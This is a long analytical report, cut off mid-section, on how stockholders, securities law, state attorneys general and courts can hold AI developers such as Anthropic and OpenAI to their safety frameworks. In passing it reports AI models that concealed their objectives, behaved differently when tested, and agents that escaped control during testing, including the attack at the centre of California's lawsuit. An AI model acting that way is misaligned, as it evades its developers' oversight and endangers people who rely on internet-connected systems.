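Former employees are freer to act, although some stock plans let the company buy back their shares. A computer component maker bought back the shares of a former employee, who then sought the company's records as a former stockholder, according to a report from the Delaware Court of Chancery.

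Venture funds can afford lawyers, but they make their money when the company's value rises. Other founders might also refuse money from a fund that had sued a famous founder. A fund with a board representative would have less need for an inspection suit, because Section 220 gives directors broader access to company records than stockholders. That director could also object to a weaker framework before the board adopted it.

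Cloud and chip suppliers have another reason to favor growth. When Anthropic went public, it also sold stock privately to seven technology companies. Zinner reports that five of them were already selling it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic had roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A supplier that forced Anthropic to delay a model could therefore lose money both as a stockholder and as a seller.

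After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4%. Their shares carry no vote on general matters, but Section 367's ownership test is based on outstanding shares, not votes, so either company could probably have met even the 2% threshold alone. Google would be an awkward plaintiff because it develops competing models, and Anthropic could portray a safety suit by Google as an attempt to slow a rival.

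A stockholder who cares more about the principle than the money, such as a researcher who resigned over safety, might still sue and accept years of litigation for a $3,000 gain. But the stockholder would need a violation of law and evidence against at least half the board, and few disputes over a framework would provide both.

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI as a nonprofit, brought the best-known lawsuit over its mission, but he did not sue as a stockholder. He challenged its turn toward profit, and a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Inspection demands at private developers are harder to track than lawsuits because they usually become public only if the company refuses and the stockholder goes to court.

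## What changes when the developer is listed on a stock exchange?

Listing makes an AI developer answerable under federal securities law for what it tells investors about safety. It also lets almost anyone buy the company's stock, but doesn't necessarily give those stockholders any control. Anthropic's public investors, for example, can sue if the company misleads them about its safety framework, but they cannot vote out directors who weaken the framework.

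Anthropic's stock began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed the next day.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which the public could buy only Class A.

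| Class | Held by | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
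| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that holders of Class A shares can never cast more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many of those shares exist. Classes F and T each consist of a single share. Anthropic warned Class A investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter." One exception is that if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its vote follows the split among the public's Class A votes. The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, but the Trust's Class T share has no expiration date.

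Ortutay reports that the Trust elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth, whom it cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee, so the Trust's hold on the fourth seat is less secure than the usual summary of four directors for the Trust and three for the founders suggests. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because it is a "controlled company," in which one person or group holds most of the votes for directors.

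The seventh board seat could decide whether a safety framework changes. Suppose the three directors elected directly by the Trust oppose a weaker threshold, and the three elected by the founders support it. The seventh director would cast the deciding vote, and the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's agreement. But the founders would still need the vote of at least one director the Trust had nominated.

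The listing also changed who fills the other seats. Before it, preferred stockholders elected one director and common stockholders elected two, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026). The founders' company can now fill all three. The post also describes a rule that let the chief executive break ties on the board. Under Delaware's default, an evenly split vote on an amendment leaves the old text in place. If Anthropic kept its tie-break rule, the chief executive, who helps propose amendments, would decide instead.

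### What Anthropic told investors about safety

In a letter to prospective investors, Anthropic's founders said they had held back the company's most capable model until its safeguards were ready, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). An investor who read this would find it hard to claim later that the company had not disclosed the possibility of another delay.

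The risk factors section, where a company lists what could hurt its stock, takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

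Anthropic was less clear about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the company told investors that it makes these decisions case by case and may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it. It also said that a safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee model safety. But Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board.

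Sharma identifies the decision-makers from the separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on most Risk Reports. The directors can change that policy after an investor who relies on it has bought the stock.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier model development only as part of an industry-wide effort. That is consistent with the company's February framework, which had already dropped its promise to hold back unilaterally.

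### What a listed company must disclose

A listed company must file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must also disclose certain events within four business days, including a director's departure and any cybersecurity incident it judges material. If someone stole the parameters of Anthropic's best model, its investors would probably hear about it within days.

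The SEC requires a company to disclose changes to the code of ethics covering its senior executives within four business days, but it has no equivalent rule for changes to a safety framework, such as a new threshold for biological weapons. Federal law also does not require companies to disclose everything investors would like to know. SB 53's 30-day deadline will usually be more useful to anyone following a statutory framework.

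The SEC requires companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk when they ask stockholders to elect directors. A developer that leaves its safety framework to management can say so, but it can't falsely claim in that disclosure that its directors approve it.

These rules exist to protect investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote very little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

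### When a safety promise is specific enough to be fraud

The main federal fraud rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. An investor suing under it must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that the investor lost money when the truth affected the stock price. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

Courts dismiss many of these suits because the statement was puffery, meaning it was too vague for anyone to rely on. When Google went public in 2004, its prospectus featured the motto "Don't be evil," and no court would let an investor sue because Google later failed to live up to it. In 2017, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had promoted the company's ethics code while violating it himself. The court held that the code stated the company's aspirations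 and was not a promise that everyone followed it. That court covers California, so its reasoning matters to Anthropic.

A specific safety claim, such as an injury rate, can expose a listed company to an expensive lawsuit because investors can prove it if the claim is false. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, investors sued Massey Energy over its statements about mine safety, including a published injury rate that they alleged was far too low. A judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2012, and it settled for $265 million.

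In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. For example, a company that says it believes it is obeying the law may mislead investors if its lawyers have just advised that it is not.

The table applies these cases to statements an AI developer might make. No court has ruled on such a statement about a frontier safety framework.

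| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "We are deeply committed to safety" | Puffery |
| "We aim to lead the industry in testing" | Puffery, or a goal that the company need not reach |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Misleading if, say, the company's safety official had just concluded that they were not |
| "An outside laboratory tests every model before release" | False if the company had released one without a test |
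| "Our board approves every change to the framework" | False if executives had made a change alone |

As the last example shows, board adoption creates a small extra risk for the company because it gives investors a specific fact to check against the minutes, instead of a vague claim about good governance.

Risk factors can also mislead investors if they present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. An appeals court let a claim against Facebook proceed on this ground in 2023. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders might misuse people's data, and the plaintiffs alleged that it already knew the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. A company can reduce the risk of such a suit by describing its failures frankly. Anthropic partly protected itself by disclosing that its models had already behaved differently when they detected a test.

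According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the first day of trading that the company would train and release its models only as quickly as it could while remaining confident of their safety. This sounds like puffery because the company would decide for itself what counts as confidence, but Amodei called the promise unequivocal, and investors could reasonably care about it. If emails showed that executives had already scheduled a release that their own safety staff opposed, an investor would have a plausible claim. Congress shields many statements about the future from such suits, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering.

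### Changing the framework before anyone is misled

Suppose a listed developer worth $1 trillion announces in February that an outside laboratory tests all its models. Its executives know that two of the last five went untested. In July, a newspaper reports the missed tests, and the stock falls by 8%, or $80 billion. Investors who bought between February and July could sue because they paid too much for their shares.

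If the company had instead announced in February that it was making the tests optional, it would have misled nobody, and investors would have no fraud claim even if an untested model later caused a disaster and the stock fell by half. Securities law therefore has much the same weakness as SB 53, because a company can avoid liability by openly lowering its standards. Its share price may even rise when it does so, if investors expect faster releases.

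One big advantage of a securities suit over a derivative suit is that the investors who bring it keep the money. But the company or its insurers usually pay, and the executives who made the decision may pay nothing. People who still own the stock therefore end up compensating those who bought at the wrong time.

### Careless directors and the prospectus

Directors face a much stricter rule for the documents used in a public offering. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought registered shares can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. The company has almost no defense. To avoid liability, its directors must prove that they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true, usually after a reasonable investigation.

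Delaware's protections for careless directors don't apply under Section 11. If Anthropic had misdescribed its release process in the prospectus, directors who signed without asking about it could owe damages. The Court of Chancery probably wouldn't hold directors liable for never asking how the process worked in practice. Directors therefore have a stronger reason under federal law to check what the company says about its safeguards than they have under Delaware law to check the safeguards themselves.

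This exposure lasts at most three years from the offering, and it may cover fewer investors than usual. In a 2023 case about Slack, the Supreme Court held that Section 11 plaintiffs must trace their shares to the challenged registration statement. Tracing is easy when insiders have to wait months before selling. But NPR reports that Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, so people who bought on the exchange may struggle to prove where their shares came from. People who bought directly in the offering would not have that problem.

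### More plaintiffs, but no more votes

Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic stock and, if the directors later ignore a warning, try to bring a derivative suit. Lawyers who want to bring such a suit will easily find a shareholder to represent. The listing also reduced to $2 million the stake needed to enforce the balancing duty.

Enforcing the Trust's own rules is much harder. Sharma notes that outside stockholders can sue to enforce them only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's current value, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but they may be the ones a stockholder wants to sue.

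Stockholders of a listed company can also submit proposals for a vote at its annual meeting. Under the SEC's longstanding rule, a stockholder qualifies after holding $25,000 of stock for one year or $2,000 for three years. A stockholder could, for instance, ask Anthropic to publish how its directors voted on each amendment to the framework. Most such proposals are only requests, and the founders could defeat any of them with the Class F share. A proposal that won most of the public stockholders' votes might still embarrass the board into acting.

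Investors' usual last resort is to replace the directors, but Anthropic has warned that its voting stockholders may find this difficult, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. This leaves little power to a stockholder who wants a stricter framework or to a hedge fund that wants Anthropic to stop delaying its models. More investors probably want faster releases than a stricter framework.

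### SpaceX and Texas law

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026 and went public that June, offers less protection to stockholders who care about safety. Elon Musk controls it, no independent trust elects its directors, and it has been a Texas corporation since 2024.

In 2025, Texas changed its law to let a listed company require stockholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they can bring a derivative suit. Tesla, another company that Musk runs, adopted the full 3% within days. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion. Unlike Delaware's threshold for suits about balancing, the Texas threshold can also cover oversight claims. If a board ignored repeated warnings about a model, only the founder and a few very large funds might be able to bring such a claim.

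The same Texas law makes the remaining claims harder to win. Stockholders suing the directors of a listed company must generally prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Directors who knowingly let xAI break its California framework could still be liable, but liability is much less clear for directors who consciously ignored a danger that no law covered.

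Texas can't stop investors from bringing federal securities claims, which belong to the investors and not to the company. But in September 2025, the SEC announced that it would no longer delay an offering because a company required investors to arbitrate those claims. Delaware changed its law the same year, and the change appears to bar Delaware companies from imposing that requirement.

The two companies also described their products to investors very differently. Gadinis notes that SpaceX presented the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its Grok chatbot as giving users more flexibility and control. SpaceX would be hard to sue for failing to show restraint, because it promised investors so little of it.

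### What stockholders won from Alphabet

Directors at Alphabet and Meta divide their attention between AI safety and other issues such as antitrust, privacy and advertising. It is also harder to show that a false statement about a safety test was material when most of the company's revenue comes from advertisements. Founders control the vote at both companies, as they do at Anthropic: Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta.

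In 2024, some Alphabet stockholders proposed that the charter of the board's audit committee explicitly cover AI oversight. The proposal failed. A year later, other stockholders won a broader change in how the board oversees risk through a lawsuit.

Two Michigan pension funds sued Alphabet's directors and executives in 2021, alleging that they had exposed the company to antitrust liability in its search, advertising and app businesses. In the 2025 settlement, Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. It also agreed to create a board committee for risk and compliance, which the audit committee had previously handled, and a committee of senior executives reporting to the chief executive. Most of these changes must stay in place for at least four years.

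The $50 million a year is only about 0.05% of Alphabet's 2024 profit. The committee may matter more, because directors who are specifically responsible for compliance will receive more warnings and find it harder to claim that a problem was someone else's concern.

Stockholders suing over AI safety could ask for similar terms, including a requirement, which no statute currently imposes, that the directors vote on any change to the framework. Defendants may agree to this more readily than to a large payment, because it costs them little and everyone can claim success. But the pension funds had unusual leverage because, by the time they settled, federal judges had found that Google illegally monopolized markets in both search and advertising technology. Meta's stockholders had similarly built their $8 billion privacy case on an earlier agreement with regulators. Stockholders who could point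 only to a weaker safety framework would have far less leverage.

### Can Anthropic still afford to say no?

Gadinis sees advantages in Anthropic's structure because directors elected by the Trust can put the public first even if the stock price falls. He is more worried about monitoring. Companies often hide their failures, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it does not monitor every deployment of its models and may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes more of its code. Protecting directors from market pressure does not help them learn about such problems.

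Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that the protection is secure. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could ally to neutralize the Trust. Dissolving it would take the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the voting stockholders. The employees now have combined equity that NPR puts at $232 billion. But they also know more about the company's safety work than almost anyone, and many joined because of it.

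Mowshowitz agrees that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help, but his own complaint is that the trustees look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. A former central banker might spot conflicts of interest very well and still have trouble judging whether a biological threshold is too high. Frazier calls the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character.

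Amodei maintains that going public makes it easier for Anthropic to do the right thing because it is financially stronger, and the figures support at least part of this. Sharma suggests that boards test their commitment to safety by working out what a 90-day delay would cost. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the offering and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Anthropic (2026) reported when it set the price that the company itself was selling almost all the shares in the offering, so the offering and a private placement brought in more than $115 billion before fees. The company could lose a whole quarter's revenue, far more than one delayed model would cost it, and still have plenty of cash.

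The developer's long-term commitments to buy computing power are much larger than its cash, so it could not delay models indefinitely. During a delay of a few months, however, the main pressure on the directors will come from the stock price, where everyone at the company can see each day how much a cautious decision has cost them.

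## Who besides stockholders can hold a board to its safety commitments?

State attorneys general can hold a board to its safety commitments, and they have unusual power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California restricted how OpenAI's directors make safety decisions. Their conditions limit the reasons directors may have for approving a weaker safety framework, but probably don't stop the company from adopting one.

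### Why a charity's control matters

At an ordinary public benefit corporation, only stockholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. An attorney general could not sue Anthropic's directors for giving humanity too little weight, although the company would still have to obey other laws, such as those against fraud.

A charity has no stockholders, and the people it exists to benefit are often too numerous to sue it themselves, so states make their attorneys general responsible for holding it to its purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore represents "all of humanity." California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has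 a similar role because the Foundation operates and holds assets there.

This gave both officials a say when OpenAI proposed in 2024 to remove its business from the nonprofit's oversight. Jennings opened a review that October, and OpenAI dropped the plan the next year. Under the restructuring it completed instead, the Foundation alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them. An attorney general who thinks the company is neglecting safety can press the Foundation's directors to use that control, and can take them to court if they act against the charity's purpose.

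### What OpenAI agreed to

California's terms are in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), a signed agreement dated October 27. Delaware's terms, which Jennings announced a day later, are largely the same.

The most unusual term, in OpenAI Group's charter, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." If delaying a model for two months would cost $2 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a major cyberattack, Anthropic's directors may weigh the lost profit against the reduced risk, but OpenAI's may not.

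Directors could still treat money as a means to the mission. A director might argue that the $2 billion would pay for safety research, or that a poorer OpenAI would leave the field to less careful rivals. The rule makes it harder to defend a decision on purely commercial grounds, but a resourceful director can probably restate many commercial arguments in terms of the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation's board. According to Delaware's summary, it can require additional safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release." OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the for-profit company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the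 information its directors regularly get.

OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the for-profit company
- a change to the mission in that company's charter
- a charter amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weaken its special class of stock
- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California

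The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no number of days. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Notice gives the officials time to object and go to court, but it does not let them veto a change. California can hire experts to review a change that requires 21 days' notice, and the Foundation must pay the experts' reasonable costs.

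Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so California would most likely ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. OpenAI cannot end it without California's written consent, and Bonta reserved all the state's other rights. Jennings also sounded willing to sue, telling Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit."

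### Would the conditions stop a weaker framework?

The memorandum does not mention the Preparedness Framework. It refers to risk thresholds without specifying what they must be or who may change them, and it does not list changes to them among the events that require notice. OpenAI could therefore raise its threshold for biological weapons without telling California in advance, unless the change also affected the committee's authority.

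The committee's approval right might cover such a change. The framework determines when the company tests a model and what safeguards the model needs, so rewriting the framework looks like an action relating to safety. But the memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring. Under the framework then in force, the chief executive decided on changes and the board could only reverse them.

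The contract between the Foundation and the company might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates monitoring the restructuring, says OpenAI also has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. OpenAI had to give the contract to California and must promptly share any material amendments, so Bonta's office should know more than the public.

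Suppose OpenAI's chief executive wants to drop a requirement that outside experts test the safeguards on dangerous models. If the contract covers framework changes, the committee has to approve the change. Its members could do so because internal tests have become more reliable, but not because outside testing delays six weeks of revenue. A competent lawyer would make sure the minutes discussed the mission, so California would have trouble proving that revenue was the real reason unless somebody had written it down.

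If the contract doesn't cover framework changes, the chief executive can drop the requirement without the committee's agreement. The mission-only rule might not prevent this, because it applies to the board. Sam Altman is a director, but he would be acting as chief executive. The other directors would have to follow the rule if they considered reversing his decision.

Even then, the committee could require outside testing of each new model, because its power to impose safeguards does not depend on the framework. But the conditions don't require OpenAI to keep the framework strict, so they protect the public more when OpenAI releases a model than when it rewrites the framework.

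### How independent is the Foundation?

All of this depends on whether the Foundation's directors are willing to overrule the company. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Kolter also said the committee had met no pushback. The dates of the two delays and the reasons for them aren't publicly known, so they might have been major confrontations or fairly routine requests for another week of testing.

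Not For Private Gain raised several concerns in its September review of OpenAI's compliance. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board. Both states required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, but about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one.

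The overlap between the boards is a serious weakness. If the company's directors approved a weaker framework, nearly the same people would have to decide, as Foundation directors, whether they had been wrong. The California agreement requires annual training on their separate duties, but this seems unlikely to change their minds.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company "ensures safety," while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." That description would worry anyone relying on the Foundation, and Not For Private Gain objects that it leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. The group is not neutral, since Tyler Whitmer, who signed its review, also represents organizations suing OpenAI, but its objection here relies on Taylor's sworn testimony.

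People who distrust the Foundation can ask an attorney general to intervene but cannot force one to. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Weeks later, the coalition asked him to examine OpenAI's dealings with the chipmaker Cerebras for conflicts of interest, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI bosses face Sacramento heat over Cerebras chip ties* (2026).

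### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, naming both the Foundation and the for-profit company as defendants. The front of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which is a charity law.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A public nuisance is an interference with a community's shared rights, such as a factory's fumes drifting over a town. California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on internet-connected computers.

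California can win on these claims without proving that OpenAI broke its safety framework or that the directors failed to oversee it. The state does accuse OpenAI, in the complaint's introduction, of failing "to comply with its own internal policies," and evidence that it broke them could help show that its assurances were false. California also blames an internal culture that it says puts growth ahead of safety. But because the state is suing the organizations, it matters little whether that culture came from the board or from executives.

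This makes the case easier to prove than a stockholder's oversight claim, which requires evidence that the directors acted in bad faith. It also puts less pressure on individual directors, who would not owe anything themselves unless California added them as defendants. In a separate consumer protection suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office is seeking to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" as OpenAI's founder and chief executive.

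California wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The size of the penalty would depend on how the judge counted violations. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe up to $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. By that count, a million misled users would bring the penalty to as much as $2.5 billion per defendant.

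A court order could do more for safety than the penalty. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every agent during testing, neither the chief executive nor the board could remove that safeguard by amending a framework. The company would have to persuade the judge to change the order, and no framework currently gives an outsider that final say.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards and promised to keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models. But this would be a weak defense to the deception claim, because a company's assurances can be false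 even if its competitors have the same problem.

### How investigators learn what happened

Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, before filing the lawsuit. An attorney general can subpoena a company without owning its stock or fitting the request within Delaware's definition of books and records. The state learned of the more than 80 incidents from OpenAI, which had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. Even so, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI stonewalled by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

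People who cannot bring a case can still help by providing information. The complaint quotes a warning from current and former employees about an "irreversible loss of control." The research organizations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings, which any regulator or director could read.

Outside watchdogs can also identify possible violations. In February, one accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, but the company disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek a penalty under that law, so the watchdog could do little more than publish its evidence and hope that he agreed.

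### What Musk v. OpenAI settled

Elon Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's founding mission. In a trial that opened in federal court in Oakland on April 27, 2026, his lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders "stole a charity." Musk wanted the company returned to a nonprofit structure, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The jury rejected his claims in May.

People who give money to a charity usually cannot sue to enforce its purpose unless they attached conditions to the gift. Otherwise, thousands of donors could each ask a court to impose their own idea of what the charity should do. OpenAI made a related argument before the trial, accusing Musk of trying to "usurp" the authority of the attorneys general who had approved its restructuring (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*).

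The verdict in Musk's case did not establish that only attorneys general can enforce a founding mission, because a jury decides one plaintiff's claims on the evidence and doesn't make rules for later cases. The case also reached trial despite the states' approval of the restructuring, so that approval did not automatically keep private plaintiffs out of court. Still, another donor would have to explain why their case was stronger than a very wealthy co-founder's.

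The verdict did not take away the states' powers either. Musk had made Bonta a party to the case, and Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). California's agreement with OpenAI preserves the state's rights in other litigation. Bonta would have trouble challenging the restructuring itself because he agreed not to object to it, but his agreement depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information.

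Musk's suit did produce public testimony that may help future plaintiffs. Kolter and Taylor testified about how the Foundation oversees the company, which they might never have had to do publicly without the suit.

### Advocacy groups that want to stop development

Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed their own case under the Unfair Competition Law four days before California sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

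The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They argue that if executives believe their products could kill everyone, and admit they cannot reliably control them, there is no justification for continuing. Under this argument, a developer could follow its safety framework perfectly and still lose if the judge thought the framework inadequate.

Unlike California, the groups are private plaintiffs, so under this law they must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and they cannot collect civil penalties. They are also asking for much more than the state is. A judge might readily order one company to monitor its tests but could be very reluctant to stop five companies from developing new models, especially if developers elsewhere would continue.

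### Public and private enforcement compared

The table compares these routes with a stockholder's derivative suit. The last column covers changes that weaken a framework, rather than failures to follow it.

| Route | Who can start it | What they must prove | Could it undo the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreements with the states | The attorneys general | OpenAI broke a term, for example by letting profit influence a safety decision | Possibly, if the committee had to approve the change and did not |
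| Charity law | The attorneys general | The Foundation's directors betrayed its purpose | Possibly, but only at OpenAI |
| Unfair competition or nuisance, by the state | California's attorney general and some local prosecutors | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice, or a public nuisance | A judge could require safeguards whatever the framework contained |
| Unfair competition, by private plaintiffs | Someone who lost money or property | The same kind of practice, and their own loss | The same, but less likely in practice |
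| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company broke its framework or another rule in the statute | No, if the company followed the rules for updates |
| A donor's suit | A donor with enforceable rights | A breach of those rights | Unlikely |
| Derivative suit | A stockholder | Usually bad faith, and a loss to the company | Rarely |

Public officials have several advantages over stockholders. They don't have to disqualify half the board, show that the company lost money or own billions of dollars of stock. They can also demand documents before they sue.

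But attorneys general have limited staff and many other responsibilities, and nobody can compel them to bring a case. They may also hesitate to restrain a major local employer. California's memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created in the state, and its first term requires the company to keep its headquarters there.

Enforcement is also slower than model development. Bonta moved quickly for a lawsuit, but he sued more than four months after the attack, and OpenAI had resumed its largest training run in August. If a company weakens its framework to release a model, that model may be obsolete before a judge decides whether the change was legal.

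## What do banks' board-approved risk limits show?

Banks' experience suggests that approving a risk limit does little good unless the board also watches how the bank measures the risk. In two well-documented failures, a bank exceeded a limit and then got back under it by changing its calculations.

An attorney general usually sues after something has gone wrong, but bank supervisors also examine banks beforehand and check whether the directors have approved written risk limits. Banks therefore provide the best available evidence of what a board vote on risk can do.

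### What a risk appetite statement contains

A risk appetite statement is a board-approved document that sets out the kinds and amounts of risk a bank will take. The main international guidance comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries. The FSB's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) calls for both words and numbers in the statement. For example, a bank might write that it will turn away customers who cannot explain where their money came from, and also set a cap on how much it could lose if interest rates jumped. The FSB wants boundaries even for risks that are hard to measure, such as money laundering.

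The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer develop the statement with the board, which approves it. Executives then divide the total among the bank's businesses, so a trading desk and a mortgage department each have their own limits.

At some institutions, executives approved the statement and the board only "noted" it. The FSB found that boards which approved the statement tended to understand it better. This is a rare direct comparison between adopting a policy and being told about it, but the FSB gave no figures, and directors who already cared about risk may have been the ones who insisted on voting. The FSB advises supervisors to check board minutes for signs that directors rubber-stamped management's recommendations.

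In 2014, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, adopted "heightened standards" for large banks. Under these standards, the board or its risk committee should approve the risk appetite statement at least once a year and approve any significant change to the bank's wider risk framework (OCC, 2023).

The standards give the risk staff a lot of independence. The head of risk reports directly to the chief executive but can go to the board at any time, and the directors or their risk committee approve the head of risk's appointment, removal and annual pay. No executive from a revenue-earning business may supervise the risk staff. If the head of risk disagrees with the chief executive about a material risk, or the chief executive seriously departs from the framework, the risk staff should tell the directors.

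The standards mostly use the word "should," but the OCC can enforce them. It communicated similar expectations informally after the 2008 financial crisis, then made them enforceable through its 2014 guidelines (Simpson Thacher, 2014). Under the OCC's *Safety and Soundness Standards* (2023), the agency can ask a bank that falls short for a plan to comply, and can then issue an order.

### One limit, from approval to correction

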